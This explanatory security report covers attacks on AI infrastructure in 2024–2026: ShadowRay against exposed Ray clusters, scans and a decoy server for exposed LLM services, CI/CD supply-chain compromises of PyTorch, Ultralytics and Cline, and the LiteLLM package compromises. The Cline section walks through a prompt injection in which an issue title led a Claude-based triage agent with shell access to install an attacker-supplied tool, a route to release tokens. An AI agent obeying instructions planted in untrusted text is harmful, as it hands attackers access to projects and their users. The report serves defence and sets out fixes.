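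Browsers limit how a page can communicate with other addresses. The researchers got around this limit with DNS rebinding, in which an attacker makes the browser treat the attacker's website and the victim's machine as the same site. The attacker could then run commands on the computer of a developer who visited a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement. Ray 2.52.0 fixed this in November 2025. According to Saglam's *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Anyscale, 2026), CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

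### Is a login now on by default?

Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication, in which a cluster's machines and users all share one secret string. Ray rejects any request without it. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the feature on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo reported the second wave of attacks.

The new login was off by default. Researcher Jonathan Leitschuh reported this as a separate vulnerability, and VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gave it a severity score of 9.3. The CVE Program, which oversees the identifiers, rejected it. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the program decided that this was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that the report conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because CVE-2023-48022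 describes behaviour that the same security model allows.

The login was still optional in August 2026. Ray 2.59 then turned it on by default for local clusters, which a developer's script starts on its own machine. If an operator starts a head node by hand without first creating a token, Ray only shows a warning and the cluster runs without a login. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster, including those that span several machines. A head node without a token will then fail to start unless the operator has turned the login off. In mid-November 2026, the documentation for the current release still included instructions for preparing for this upgrade.

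The large remote clusters that attackers want most are therefore the last to get the protection, and they get it only when someone upgrades them. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Everyone on a cluster shares one token, and Ray has no access controls to separate one developer from another. Ray's security page still tells operators to keep clusters on a controlled network.

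### The ShadowRay attacks

Oligo disclosed the first campaign, which it named ShadowRay, in March 2024. Oligo described ShadowRay as the first known attack campaign against AI workloads. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters, stole passwords and tokens, and copied data from running programs.

The second campaign was discovered in early November 2025, although Lumelsky and Elbaz think it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers were a different group, using the name IronErn440.

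The attackers looked for victims by sending a small job to Ray addresses across the internet. The job made each server that ran it contact a web address the attackers were watching, so they could see which servers had run their command. If a later job failed, they read the error message on the open dashboard and corrected their script.

Once inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to spread through it. Ray lets a program choose which machine runs a task, so they listed all the machines and sent their script to each one. They also used captured clusters to search for other open clusters, so the attack spread much like a worm.

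They had several ways to keep their access:

- A scheduled task downloaded and ran their latest script every 15 minutes, at first from GitLab, a site for storing code.
- Programs disguised as system services restarted the mining software.
- The attackers added their own SSH key, which allows a login without a password, to the root account.
- Captured machines opened connections to the attackers' servers, giving them a command line. One of these stayed open for 22 hours.

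GitLab removed the attackers' repository on 5 November, but they had a new one on GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours. Removing a repository stops the updates, but the SSH keys still work and the Ray API is still open.

The attackers also tried to avoid detection. Their scripts used about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave the mining software the names of ordinary system processes. On one system, Ray's dashboard showed the GPU as idle while 23.9 GB of its memory was in use. Several criminal groups were competing for the same machines, so the scripts also shut down rival miners and blocked the services those miners connected to.

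### What the attackers took

The attackers took computing power. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. They also used some machines to try to knock websites offline, and they stole database passwords, including one set that gave full control of a company's production database.

The evidence that the attackers stole models is weaker. Lumelsky and Elbaz found cloud tokens, private models, source code and user data on captured machines, and the attackers could have read all of it. One server was connected to a network drive holding 240 GB of compressed code, models and datasets. The report does not show that the attackers copied the models, but a victim would still have to assume they copied everything they could reach, and replace every password and token on the cluster.

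The number of victims is also unclear. Lumelsky and Elbaz give the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet as more than 200,000 in one place and more than 230,000 in another, including some decoys set up by researchers. They confirmed that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised, but gave no total. Their account of the first campaign describes thousands of exposed servers and also thousands of compromised ones. If both figures are right, attackers had broken into a large share of all the exposed clusters, but Lumelsky and Elbaz may be using the two terms loosely.

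The 200,000 figure is therefore an estimate of how many servers attackers could target. The confirmed victims are the clusters that Oligo examined, and the report describes only some of them.

### How many AI servers are open to strangers?

Ray is one of many AI programs that people leave reachable from the internet. Hammouchi and Lenzini's figure of 320,102 exposed services comes from *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025). A peer-reviewed version, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), uses the same data from 20 April 2025.

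The researchers used FOFA, a search engine for devices and services on the internet, to find signs of 15 programs, such as a typical page title or network port. They then took 158 kinds of API request from the programs' documentation and checked which ones the servers answered without a login. The table shows seven of the programs.

| Program | Main use | Services found | Answered without a login |
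|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ollama | Running models on one's own machine | 155,423 | 14.69% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page for such models | 37,242 | 0.02% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Writing and running Python in a browser | 24,531 | 6.63% |
| ComfyUI | Building image-generation workflows | 15,219 | 5.72% |
| vLLM | Inference server | 6,077 | 0.32% |
| llama.cpp | Running compressed models | 4,234 | 7.53% |
| Ray Serve | Serving models on a Ray cluster | 365 | 1.06% |

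Across the 13 programs the team could compare, about 26,300 services answered requests from strangers, or roughly 8% of those found. Nearly nine in ten of those that answered were Ollama servers. For most of the other programs, few servers answered.

A server that responds to a stranger doesn't always let them do much. About 14% of Ollama servers revealed their version number or the models they were running, but only 0.19%, about 300 servers, responded to a request to generate text. The Jupyter servers, which exist to run code, answered only a request for version information. These figures may be low partly because the team sent only harmless, read-only requests, which a server might reject even if it would accept a real prompt.

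The first test of Ollama also shows that scans can easily mislead. In a sample of 877 servers, 35% responded, but more than half of the responses were identical filler text. Excluding these lowers the rate to 15%, though the paper's summary still gives 35%.

Some of the 320,102 services may not be AI servers. One web domain, nellasushi.es, accounted for 3,192 of the ComfyUI results, about a fifth of them, and also appeared in the results for Jan, llama.cpp and vLLM. Hou and colleagues think such domains belong to automated hosting systems that reuse the same setup. The domains could also be decoys or junk pages that happen to match the search terms. The team checked samples by hand and estimated that, on average, 2.8% of its results were wrong.

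Counts of exposed Ray services vary widely with the search method. Hou and colleagues found 365 in April 2025, and Oligo counted more than 200,000 seven months later. Hou and colleagues looked only for Ray Serve, one part of Ray, while Oligo counted Ray dashboards using a different search engine, Shodan. The number of exposed clusters may also have grown, but probably not by a factor of 500.

### Defaults and the instructions that undo them

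Ollama initially accepts connections only from its own machine, but its instructions for sharing it with other users tell the operator to accept connections on every network interface. Ollama has no login, so an operator who follows the instructions on a machine with a public address opens it to everyone. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe this more accurately than Hou and colleagues, who write that Ollama is open to the public internet by default.

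Other developers have chosen different defaults. LiteLLM listens on every network interface by default, according to Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI Live Campaigns Mapping the Internet's Exposed LLM Backends*. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, by default listens only on its own machine, requires a login and warns operators against changing the address. Zenity Labs still found OpenClaw servers open to the internet. Safe defaults won't stop every operator from exposing a server, but they require a deliberate change before strangers can get in.

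### What a decoy server recorded

A scan can find open servers, but it doesn't show whether anyone is attacking them. To find out, Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD, a decoy system (or honeypot) that imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and the APIs of large model providers.

InferD never runs a model or any code it receives. When a visitor asks for a list of models or an answer to a prompt, it picks a prewritten reply and changes a few details so that repeated requests don't get identical replies. A firewall rule in the operating system also stops it from opening connections to other machines, so an attacker can't use it against anyone else. A real model would have made the decoy more convincing, but attackers could have misused the model.

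The researchers ran InferD on one server for eight weeks, from May to July 2026. The first visitors arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the address. InferD recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Most visitors were only checking what the server offered, since 71% of the addresses sent a single request and nearly two thirds of all requests asked for either the list of models or the front page. Many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services.

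The serious attack was an attempt to steal cloud credentials, made in 601 requests from three addresses. It targeted a LiteLLM feature that tests the connection to an outside tool and, on a real server, can start any program the request names. The attackers' program would have searched the machine for about 80 kinds of named secret, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and then used the server's cloud identity to look for more. The API's normal reply would have carried everything it found back to the attackers, so a company that watches only for suspicious outgoing connections would probably have missed the theft.

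A second version of the program appeared three days after the first, with added code for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, which manages containers, so someone was evidently still developing it. The software at all three addresses identified itself in the same unusual way, so the attackers probably shared a tool, but they may not have been one group.

InferD also contained fake keys for attackers to steal, and nobody used one. We can learn little from this about how often criminals use stolen keys, because the researchers had not yet planted the fake ones anywhere that criminals collect keys. InferD also recorded no AI agent carrying out an attack in several steps. It answers within milliseconds and can't solve even a simple problem, so a capable attacker could have recognised it as a decoy and left without revealing anything.

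### What scans and decoys miss

InferD had only one location and did not imitate Ray, so it cannot show whether the ShadowRay attacks continued into 2026. It also does not show how often attacks succeed, and it could not have detected attacks that came through a developer's browser or started inside a company's network.

The internet-wide scan had other limits. Hou and colleagues could not tell whether a server belonged to a hospital or a hobbyist, and they did not try to break into any. Their count is also more than a year and a half old.

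A company's ordinary security scanners may miss its own AI servers. Yang and colleagues explain that many scanners have no signatures for software this new and misread its irregular version numbers. The scanners also look mainly for coding mistakes, but the usual problem is a server that requires no login.

Counting victims requires looking inside the affected machines. Oligo could do this for some Ray clusters, partly because an open dashboard shows any visitor the cluster's job history, including the attackers' jobs. Most other AI servers keep no such public record, and their owners have little reason to announce a break-in.

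## PyTorch, Ultralytics and Cline: outside contributions that reach the release pipeline

Unlike most operators of exposed Ray clusters, open-source projects deliberately let strangers in. Anyone with a free GitHub account can propose a change or report a problem, and the project's workflows often respond automatically. At PyTorch in 2023, Ultralytics in 2024 and Cline in 2026, outsiders could exploit this automation to reach the tokens used to publish releases. Security researchers carried out the PyTorch attack as a test. At Ultralytics and Cline, unknown attackers published versions without the developers' approval.

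### Which workflows run for an outsider

An outsider can't edit a project's repository, so they change a copy of it, called a "fork", and open a pull request. The ordinary trigger for testing such a change is pull_request. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this trigger runs the workflow file as it would look with the change merged. The outsider may have rewritten that file, so GitHub gives the job read-only permissions and no secrets.

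Some jobs need more access, such as a workflow that labels new pull requests and so has to write to the repository. For such jobs, GitHub offers a trigger called pull_request_target, which takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, the main version of its code. The outsider can't change that file, so GitHub lets the job use the project's secrets and a token with write permission.

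This is safe until the workflow fetches the outsider's code and runs it. Developers often set it up that way because their tests need something private, such as a company package registry. Building or testing the fetched code runs whatever the outsider put in the build script or the list of dependencies, with access to the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". The 2026 compromise of the security scanner Trivy began with one, according to *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026).

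The table compares these two triggers with the other main ones. Its last column describes how the build cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, worked until June 2026.

| What happens | Who can do it | Whose workflow file runs | Tokens and secrets | Default branch's cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request from a fork (pull_request) | Anyone | The outsider's version | Read-only token, no other secrets | Could not change it |
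| Pull request from a fork (pull_request_target) | Anyone | The project's | Secrets, possibly a write token | Could add entries |
| New issue or comment | Anyone | The project's | Secrets, possibly a write token | Could add entries |
| Change pushed to the default branch | Collaborators | The project's | Secrets, possibly a write token | Could add entries |

The project's settings determine whether the token can write. The default has been read-only since 2023, but SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, warns that older repositories and organisations may still have the earlier, broader setting.

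GitHub (2021) also began requiring a maintainer to approve workflows for first-time contributors, and to approve again if the contributor changed the code. By default, contributors no longer needed approval once the project had accepted one of their changes. The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates actions/checkout to Block Common Pwn Request Attack Patterns* (2026) points out that the pull_request_target trigger skips this approval step. That trigger also gives outsiders' pull requests the most access.

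### Runners and caches that outlast a job

A job with no secrets can still do damage if it leaves something behind for a job that has them. GitHub's own runners give each job a fresh machine, but projects that need unusual hardware often connect their own machines, which GitHub calls self-hosted runners. In the standard setup that the PyTorch researchers described, such a machine kept its files between jobs, and a program started by one job could keep running during later ones. Any workflow in the repository could use the machine, including one that an outsider had rewritten in a pull request.

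GitHub advises against using self-hosted runners in public repositories, but it once made this mistake. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes how Khan used a badly configured runner to reach GitHub's internal systems. Khan could very probably have put malicious code into the images GitHub uses to start its hosted runners. He reported the problem and received a $20,000 reward.

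Jobs can share files through the build cache even when each one runs on a fresh machine. Downloading a project's dependencies takes time, so a workflow can save them for later jobs. Each saved entry has a key, often calculated from the list of dependencies, and a job that requests that key receives the saved files. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that any job running on the default branch could write to that branch's cache, even if its workflow file contained no reference to caching.

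An attacker who controlled such a job could save altered files under a key that the release job would later request. This attack, called cache poisoning, would make the release job run the attacker's code even though its own workflow file and the project's source code were clean.

### PyTorch: what a corrected typo made possible

John Stawinski, of the security company Praetorian, and Adnan Khan reported the PyTorch weakness to Meta's bug-reward programme in August 2023 and published their account in January 2024. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* describes the weakness as one case of a wider problem with self-hosted runners.

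PyTorch had more than 70 workflows and several self-hosted runners that kept their files between jobs. Earlier pull requests showed that workflows from returning contributors ran without approval, so Stawinski and Khan submitted a correction for a typo in a documentation file. Once PyTorch accepted it, they counted as contributors.

Their next pull request changed a workflow so that it ran their script on three of the self-hosted runners. They marked it as a draft, so the maintainers got no notification. On each machine, the script installed another copy of GitHub's own runner software and connected it to a private GitHub account that the researchers controlled. Security tools were unlikely to flag this, because the machines already ran this software and communicated with GitHub. The researchers confirmed that they had root access on one of the machines.

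Stawinski and Khan's own job had no useful secrets, so they waited for one that did. A workflow usually starts by downloading the repository, and at the time this step left the job's token in a settings file on the runner. They read that file while another job was running and got a token with write permission. The token stopped working when the job ended, but PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour, so they could take another.

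They used one token to delete the logs of their own jobs and to add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release. They could have uploaded a malicious file to the release's page just as easily.

They also wanted tokens that would last longer. A weekly workflow used two, but it ran on GitHub's machines, which they could not access. Their stolen job tokens did not let them edit the workflow file, but on their own branch they could edit a script that the workflow called. They ran the workflow on that branch and had it print both tokens in encrypted form so that nobody else could use them. The tokens belonged to PyTorch's automated accounts and gave access to more than 93 repositories, with administrator rights on several.

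In the same way, they took keys to Amazon storage that held PyTorch releases and confirmed that the keys let them write to it. They did not know who downloaded releases from that storage, so it is unclear how many users a malicious file there would have reached.

Stawinski and Khan stopped there, without replacing any release files or adding anything to PyTorch's main code. They believed one automated account could have proposed a malicious change and another could have approved it. Earlier pull requests suggested this would work, but they did not try it. They had gone further than running code on a runner because companies often gave unclear answers to reports that showed only that.

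PyTorch had already been warned earlier in 2023, when another researcher, Marcus Young, ran code on one of its runners and earned $10,000. Stawinski and Khan got $5,000, plus 10% because Meta was slow to pay.

They recommended requiring approval for every outside contributor. PyTorch chose different controls, which they did not test in detail. Approval is simple, but it depends on a busy maintainer reading the change properly. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to be especially alert to edited workflow files. A runner that the project wipes after each job gives better protection, because a mistaken approval then exposes only that job. The runner also has to be separate from the company's internal network, or the outsider's code could attack other machines during the job.

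### Ultralytics: a command in a branch name

Ultralytics publishes a widely used Python library for computer vision, including models that find objects in images. One of its workflows used the pull_request_target trigger and inserted the name of the outsider's branch into a script. GitHub fills in such values before the runner executes the script, so the branch name becomes part of the script, and the runner can execute a command contained in the name. Triton had the same kind of flaw in its handling of model names.

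On 4 December 2024, an account called openimbot opened two odd-looking draft pull requests to exploit this, according to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*. Someone had previously reported a similar flaw in another Ultralytics repository, so the organisation also had some warning.

The attacker then poisoned the cache that the release job used. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) finds that two malicious versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, came from the project's normal publishing workflow. The malicious code entered during the build, so reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed it.

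Version 8.3.41 appeared on the evening of 4 December and stayed available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The developers released 8.3.42 as a fix, but the cache was still poisoned, so people who updated to protect themselves installed malicious code again. Version 8.3.42 was available for an hour.

On 7 December, the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI. This time they used an old PyPI token that was still valid and that the workflow could still read. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project switched to trusted publishing. Version 8.3.45 was available for about eight hours.

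*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) identifies the payload as XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. It attributes all four malicious versions to the compromised workflow, but PyPI's records support this only for the first two.

The miner probably helped people discover the attack. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that one user complained of a processor running at 100%, and another noticed that the package differed from the code on GitHub. Code that quietly copied passwords might have gone unnoticed for longer. There is no reliable count of the machines that ran the miner.

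Provenance attestations let PyPI tell the two waves apart. The December 4 and 5 versions had genuine attestations because the real workflow had built and published them, so investigators knew to look for malicious code in the source or the build. The December 7 versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token. An installer that required attestations would have rejected the token uploads but accepted the versions built from the poisoned cache.

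The simple fix for the branch-name flaw is to store the name in a variable and pass it to the script as data, so the shell never treats it as part of the script. Legit Security's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* also recommends that a maintainer approve such workflows before they run, since a person would probably have noticed the strange branch name. PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches when building releases. After a break-in, they should replace every long-lived token, including ones they think they no longer use.

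### Cline: instructions in an issue title

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million installs, according to its developers. On 21 December 2025, they added a workflow in which an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude read and answered each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent was allowed to run commands on the runner.

The workflow put the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as a single text, and it may follow instructions that appear in the material. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. It resembles the Ultralytics flaw but is harder to fix. A script can receive a branch name as a separate variable that the command line never interprets, but there is no equally reliable way to separate a model's instructions from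 its material. The safer approach is therefore to limit what the agent can do if someone misleads it.

Khan tested the attack in a copy of Cline's repository, using a personal Anthropic account. The title of the test issue looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper tool before continuing. The tool's address appeared to belong to Cline's project, because GitHub also makes changes from a fork available under the original project's address. Installing the tool automatically ran a script inside it, so the agent could not inspect the script first. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in every test.

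On its own, this gave an attacker little, because the workflow's token could read the code and edit issues but not change the code, and the only other secret was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. The publishing tokens were in a different workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night at about 02:00 UTC. But the nightly workflow restored its dependencies from a cache that the issue workflow could write to.

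A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but a change GitHub made in November 2025 weakened this protection. GitHub began deleting the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache grew past 10 GB, instead of once every 24 hours. An attacker could then fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the real entries and save malicious ones under the same keys, all within minutes and in a single job.

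The tokens for Cline's nightly release could also publish the main product. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for code-editor extensions, tie each token to a publisher rather than to one extension. The JavaScript package registry npm can restrict a token to one package, but Cline published its nightly and normal versions under the same package name. The main release workflow for Cline's extension did not use the cache, but the nightly job's equivalent tokens made that precaution ineffective.

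Khan tested only the prompt injection, in a separate repository, and did not poison Cline's cache or take its tokens. Khan had used the same cache technique successfully against other projects, so there was good reason to expect the rest of the attack to work.

### What the attacker did to Cline

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks. Cline did not deal with the flaw until Khan published the details on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable workflow within half an hour.

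By that time, someone else had probably used it. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs had failed in an unusual way that matched traces of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had made public. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing tokens.

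One npm token still worked because Cline's staff had deleted the wrong one, according to the company's *Post-mortem* (2026). They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed token.

At 03:26 Pacific time on 17 February, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous version was an added installation script that installed OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 that morning, so the bad one was the latest version for about eight hours. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) gives the same publication time and change.

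The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of people affected was probably lower, because automated systems also download packages. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no other unauthorised releases, and its editor extensions were not affected.

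Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and says it poses no security risk. This plays down the incident somewhat, because people who updated a coding tool got an AI agent they had not asked for, and the same script could have installed anything else.

The unauthorised version appeared eight days after Khan's disclosure, but the vulnerable workflow had been gone for most of that time. The attacker had probably stolen the token earlier, perhaps during the strange failures around the start of February. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) instead says that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure. Khan considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but nobody has published proof that the attacker used it.

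Cline has since removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using caches in any job that holds publishing tokens. It now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens, and when it revokes a token, it checks that token directly instead of relying on a management page. Any future AI issue automation will have read-only access. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate package name and account, so that stolen nightly tokens would not give an attacker control of the main product.

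Cline said that giving a model command-line access while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". An agent that sorts issues mostly needs to read text and apply labels, so a project would lose little by removing the agent's command-line access.

### The connection between the three attacks

In each case, a job that handled an outsider's code or text shared something with a job that could publish releases.

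| | PyTorch | Ultralytics | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider supplied | An edited workflow | A branch name | An issue title |
| What the jobs shared | A self-hosted runner | The build cache | The build cache |
| What came of it | Researchers edited a release title and took working keys | Four malicious versions | One unauthorised version |
| Main fix | Wipe the runner after each job | Treat branch names as data and build releases without a shared cache | Take the command line away from the agent and build releases without a shared cache |

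The Cline column describes both the route Khan set out and the version someone later published, although the two are only probably linked.

A developer who reviewed these workflows one at a time could easily have missed the danger, because PyTorch's test jobs and Cline's issue workflow both had limited permissions. It is more useful to start with the jobs that hold publishing tokens and check what else can change the files or machines those jobs use. If the contract company's library had a public repository, the company would have to check its nightly test releases this way too.

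Such mistakes are fairly common. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported that a security company had scanned about 30,000 important repositories and found more than 300 with a workflow that an outsider could fully exploit. That is only about 1%, but a single popular package can have millions of users.

### GitHub's later changes

For years, GitHub documented these dangers and left it to project owners to avoid them. In November 2026, two security developers at the Python Software Foundation wrote that dangerous triggers had "repeatedly" caused real incidents, according to Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026). By then, GitHub had begun to change its defaults.

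A project could fix a vulnerable workflow on its default branch but leave the bad version on an old branch. An attacker could then run that version by opening a pull request against the old branch. Since 8 December 2025, pull_request_target has always used the workflow file on the default branch, as announced in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025).

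GitHub made larger changes after the Cline incident. In its March 2026 plan for safer workflows, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that attackers were targeting the build automation itself. In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard action for downloading a repository so that it no longer fetches a fork's code in the most common kinds of pwn request. Developers can turn this protection off or bypass it by fetching the code with another tool.

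The download change would probably have done little to stop these three attacks. The researchers who attacked PyTorch used the ordinary pull_request trigger, the Ultralytics attacker put the command in a branch name, and Khan's route into Cline started with a GitHub issue.

The cache change later that month was more relevant. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), workflows that an outsider can start may now read the default branch's cache but not write to it. This blocks the path the Ultralytics attacker used and the one Khan described at Cline. The change does not protect secrets already available to the job the outsider starts. Projects can also restore a workflow's write access with an explicit setting, which brings back the old risk.

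GitHub's strongest measure is to block pull_request_target by default in public repositories. It postponed the change by a month, to 2 December 2026, and scheduled two two-hour trial blocks in November so that developers could see which workflows would fail. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) says projects can still allow the trigger for all or selected workflows. The rule would have stopped the 2024 Ultralytics attack at the start, unless the developers had made such an exception. It would not have helped Cline, because issues can still start workflows.

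Version 12 of npm, which GitHub owns, turns off installation scripts by default, according to GitHub's overview of its 2026 changes. With that setting, Cline 2.3.0 would not have installed OpenClaw unless the user approved the script. But an attacker who knew about the setting could have changed Cline's program instead and waited for people to start it.

The PyTorch problem depends most on what repository owners do. Since June 2026, they have been able to restrict who can start workflows and which events can trigger them (GitHub, 2026). GitHub has also begun to hold suspicious workflow runs until an owner approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. This may stop some malicious changes, but a harmless-looking one could still get through. According to GitHub's documentation, owners are still responsible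 for keeping self-hosted runners away from internal systems and ensuring that no later job reuses them.

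## LiteLLM: one AI gateway compromised twice in 2026

Attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway, twice in 2026. In March, attackers stole a publishing token through a security scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline ran. In October, an attacker used a key that LiteLLM's staff had accidentally published in May and never revoked. Both times, the malicious versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran them.

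### Why a gateway holds so many keys

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own API and require their own key. LiteLLM lets a company's programs send requests to all of them in one format. It translates each request, adds the right provider's key and passes the answer back. A company can use LiteLLM as a Python library inside a program, or as a proxy, a separate server that many programs share.

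The proxy can give each team a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway, so most staff never handle the providers' keys. But this puts all the real keys in one place. Brandefense, a security company, notes that a production proxy also holds the password to its own database. An attacker who can run code in the gateway's process gets all of these without needing more permissions or a second machine. If the gateway runs on a hosting platform, the platform has the keys too. Brandefense says a security incident at Railway, one such platform, put keys at risk this way in October 2026.

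LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month at the time of the March attack, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. The number of users is much smaller, because build pipelines often download the same package again for every job. Some users never chose LiteLLM, since AI agent frameworks and similar tools install it as a dependency. The contract company could have it on its developers' laptops and build machines without having set up a gateway.

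### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM's publishing token

Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities in container images, files and configuration. Thousands of projects run it in their CI/CD pipelines. Trend Micro points out that a scanner needs broad access to whatever it scans, including environment variables and the runner's memory. Pipelines often keep tokens in both, so an attacker who can alter the scanner can collect them.

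The Trivy compromise began with a pull_request_target workflow that an outsider could exploit. Aqua replaced the stolen credentials, but according to SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, it did not fully revoke one of them. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used Trivy's automated account to publish a malicious release, version 0.69.4, on GitHub and in Docker registries.

The group also tampered with the GitHub action that many projects use to run Trivy. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag, such as a version number, and anyone who can write to the action's repository can move a tag to different code. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers moved 75 of 76 tags, while other accounts give 76 of 77, so even a project that had chosen an older version would almost certainly have run the malicious code.

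LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI rather than GitHub Actions, so it was probably compromised through the malicious Trivy release, not the moved tags. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the pipeline installed the compromised version automatically. A pipeline that doesn't specify a version generally gets the newest one. The altered scanner then had access to LiteLLM's PyPI token.

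LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the compromise originated with Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is more definite, attributing the malicious releases to an API token exposed through Trivy.

The attackers used the token to upload two altered packages, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI on 24 March. They did not change LiteLLM's source code or use its release workflow, although SC Media's account wrongly gives the impression that the pipeline inserted the malicious code. Because the altered packages did not match the code on GitHub, comparing the two can reveal this kind of attack. LiteLLM later compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the GitHub code and found that they all matched.

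The LiteLLM compromise was part of a series of attacks. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to CanisterWorm, a malicious program that spread through npm, and then to KICS, a security scanner made by Checkmarx. Akamai dates the KICS attack to 23 March, the day before LiteLLM's. On 27 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of telnyx, a Python package for a communications service. They used credentials stolen in earlier attacks to carry out later ones, which let them move quickly between unrelated companies.

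### Why the malware ran even if nobody used LiteLLM

The two March versions ran their malicious code under different conditions. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that in 1.82.7 the code was in the proxy component, so it ran only when a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, also contained a startup file.

Each time Python starts, it looks in the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in ".pth". These files normally list other folders where Python should look for libraries, but Python executes any line that begins with "import" as code. Any package can add a .pth file when it is installed, and the code in that file then runs at the start of every Python program in the same environment, even programs that don't use the package. A developer who installed version 1.82.8 and then ran a script to rename photographs would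 have started the malware.

Installation put the startup file in place, and the malware ran when the next Python program started. On a build machine that often happens within seconds, so PyPI's statement that the malware ran on installation is only slightly inexact.

The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and Kubernetes tokens. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an internet address that looked like LiteLLM's. NHS Digital, which issued an alert to British health organisations, said the malware also installed something that would survive a restart. So deleting the package was not enough to clean an infected machine.

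The startup file also exposed the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware launched a second Python process, which read the same startup file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. This happened to a researcher named McMahon, who traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings on the site of FutureSearch, an AI research company. The theft could have gone on for much longer if the attackers had tested their file more carefully.

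The attackers also tried to slow the response. Integrity360, a security company, reports that at 12:44 UTC they flooded the GitHub discussion of the attack with automated comments. They then used a maintainer's stolen account to close the discussion as "not planned".

### How long were the March versions available?

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital gives the same starting time but puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, repeat LiteLLM's figure and add that the company and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00.

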